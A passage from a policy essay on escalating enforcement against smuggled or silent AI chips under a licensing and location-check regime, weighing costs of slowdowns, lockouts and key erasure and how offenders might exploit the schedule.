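| 3 | Query to the registered owner | Technician starts looking for the fault | Shell company claims the chip is away for repair |
| 4 | Owner can explain or reconnect | Firewall fixed, check passed, case closed | Regulator asks for a repair record and gets none |
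| 7 | License renewal due | Renewed | Refused; the shell company's new orders go on hold |
| 10 | | Runs at full speed | Buyer switches the chip on, offline, with 14 days left |
| 24 | License runs out | Runs at full speed | Drops to 1% speed |
| 31 | Seven days at 1% are over | Runs at full speed | Locks |

Until day 3, the regulator can't tell the two chips apart, so it treats them the same way. The university loses no computing time. The smuggler's customer gets 14 days at full speed, worth $672 at $2 an hour, and then seven days at 1% speed, worth about $3. A buyer who understood this would not pay $40,000 for the chip.

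Suppose instead that the query goes to someone who left the university two years ago, and nobody sees it. The regulator refuses renewal on day 7, and the chip drops to 1% speed on day 14. The university gets in touch with the contact given in the error message and proves where the chip is, and the regulator issues a license the next day. The lost day of computing costs about $48, unless the chip was part of a larger job. A warning before the license ran out would have let the staff move any large job to a spare chip.

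In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its allowance when it loses power. A smuggled chip would then arrive with no license, and the buyer could use it only if spare licenses came with it. The same rule would require the university's chip to get a new license after every power cut.

If the chip drops to 1% speed by slowing its clock, and the meter counts clock cycles, the chip uses only as many cycles in seven days as it would in 1.7 hours at full speed. A designer who mistakenly set the limit at seven days of full-speed cycles would let the chip run at 1% speed for almost two years before it locked.

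### What mild steps give an offender

Two weeks of full speed may be worth a lot to someone who needs a chip for one job, though it is worth little to someone who bought it to use for years. A forbidden job that takes a day would finish before the regulator sent its query. A company that cut off its own cluster of 100,000 chips just after a renewal could complete 14 days of a 60-day training run (23%) and save the partly trained model to continue elsewhere. Shorter licenses would help against the large run, but not against the one-day job.

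Escalating in steps also gives offenders information they can exploit. If the schedule is public, a smuggler knows when each step takes effect and can take a chip just after its authorization renews. An owner can also miss a check on purpose to find out how fast the regulator reacts. Keeping the schedule secret would be worse, because honest owners need to know how long they have to repair a fault. The regulator can publish the consequences but make the checks unpredictable.

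An escalation ladder that resets after each passed check is easy to exploit. An owner could keep a chip out of contact for six days of every week and reconnect it on the seventh, leaving its location unknown 86% of the time. The remedy is to add up the missed days. If the regulator allowed six in any 90-day period before refusing renewal, the same owner could hide the chip only about 7% of the time. Honest owners with unreliable connections would reach this limit more often, so they would need another way to prove the chip's location, such as a visit from an inspector.

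### What a harsh first step gains

An immediate lockout would deny the ten diverted chips their two weeks of computing, worth about $675 each, or $6,750 in total. It would also lock out every honest owner whose chip misses a check. With 1,000 honest failures a day and a loss of $60 for each 30-hour lockout, the idle chips alone would cost owners about $22 million a year. Bricking those chips instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $30 million a day.

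Immediate lockout also adds little deterrence if the later steps are reliable. Slow escalation reduces the value of a smuggled chip from $40,000 to $675, and immediate lockout reduces it to roughly zero. Few buyers who would accept a 98% loss would be put off by a 100% loss. Deterrence depends more on whether buyers believe that the lockout will happen and will hold. Locking the chip two weeks earlier makes little difference to a buyer who expects to defeat the lockout.

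Treaties between governments may depend even more on how quickly violations are detected than on how severe the response is. In a simple game-theoretic model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement to limit AI development is stable if the other parties detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The participants must also put the chance of catastrophe without an agreement at 10% or more, and not see winning as much better than keeping the existing balance of power. Under those conditions, a quick report could be enough to keep governments in the agreement without an automatic lockout. But the model assumes that governments judge the risks this way.

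### When to skip steps

A regulator should skip milder responses when waiting won't improve the evidence or when the harm will happen before gradual escalation reaches a useful response. A physical attack on the chip's case meets both conditions, so the chip should erase its keys without waiting for an official.

Fast replies to landmark servers inside a forbidden area also justify skipping the query, because network delays can only make replies slower. The regulator still has to rule out a stolen identity key and an error in the record of the chip's permitted locations, but it can do that while the chip is locked.

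For weaker evidence, the regulator can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of acting now. If an offender does h dollars of harm per day, waiting d days costs p × h × d on average, while an immediate response costs (1 − p) × C1. After one missed check, p is about 1%. If the harm is $48 of stolen computing a day, a seven-day wait costs about $3 and an immediate 30-hour lockout costs $59, so the regulator should wait. If the chip might be doing work that causes $10,000 of harm a day, the same wait costs $700, so the regulator should lock the chip immediately. As with C2 in the threshold rule, the official who chooses h should have to record the figure and explain it.

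An owner's record can also justify starting with a more severe response. If a company has already lost 50 chips without explanation, the regulator could refuse renewal after two days without contact instead of seven.

When a failed server or network makes thousands of chips miss their checks at once, the regulator should pause escalation by suspending the count of silent days for all of them. It should also issue short-term licenses to every affected chip that can still receive one. The pause should last only a few days at a time, because an offender who learned that outages bring licenses despite missed checks would have a reason to cause one.
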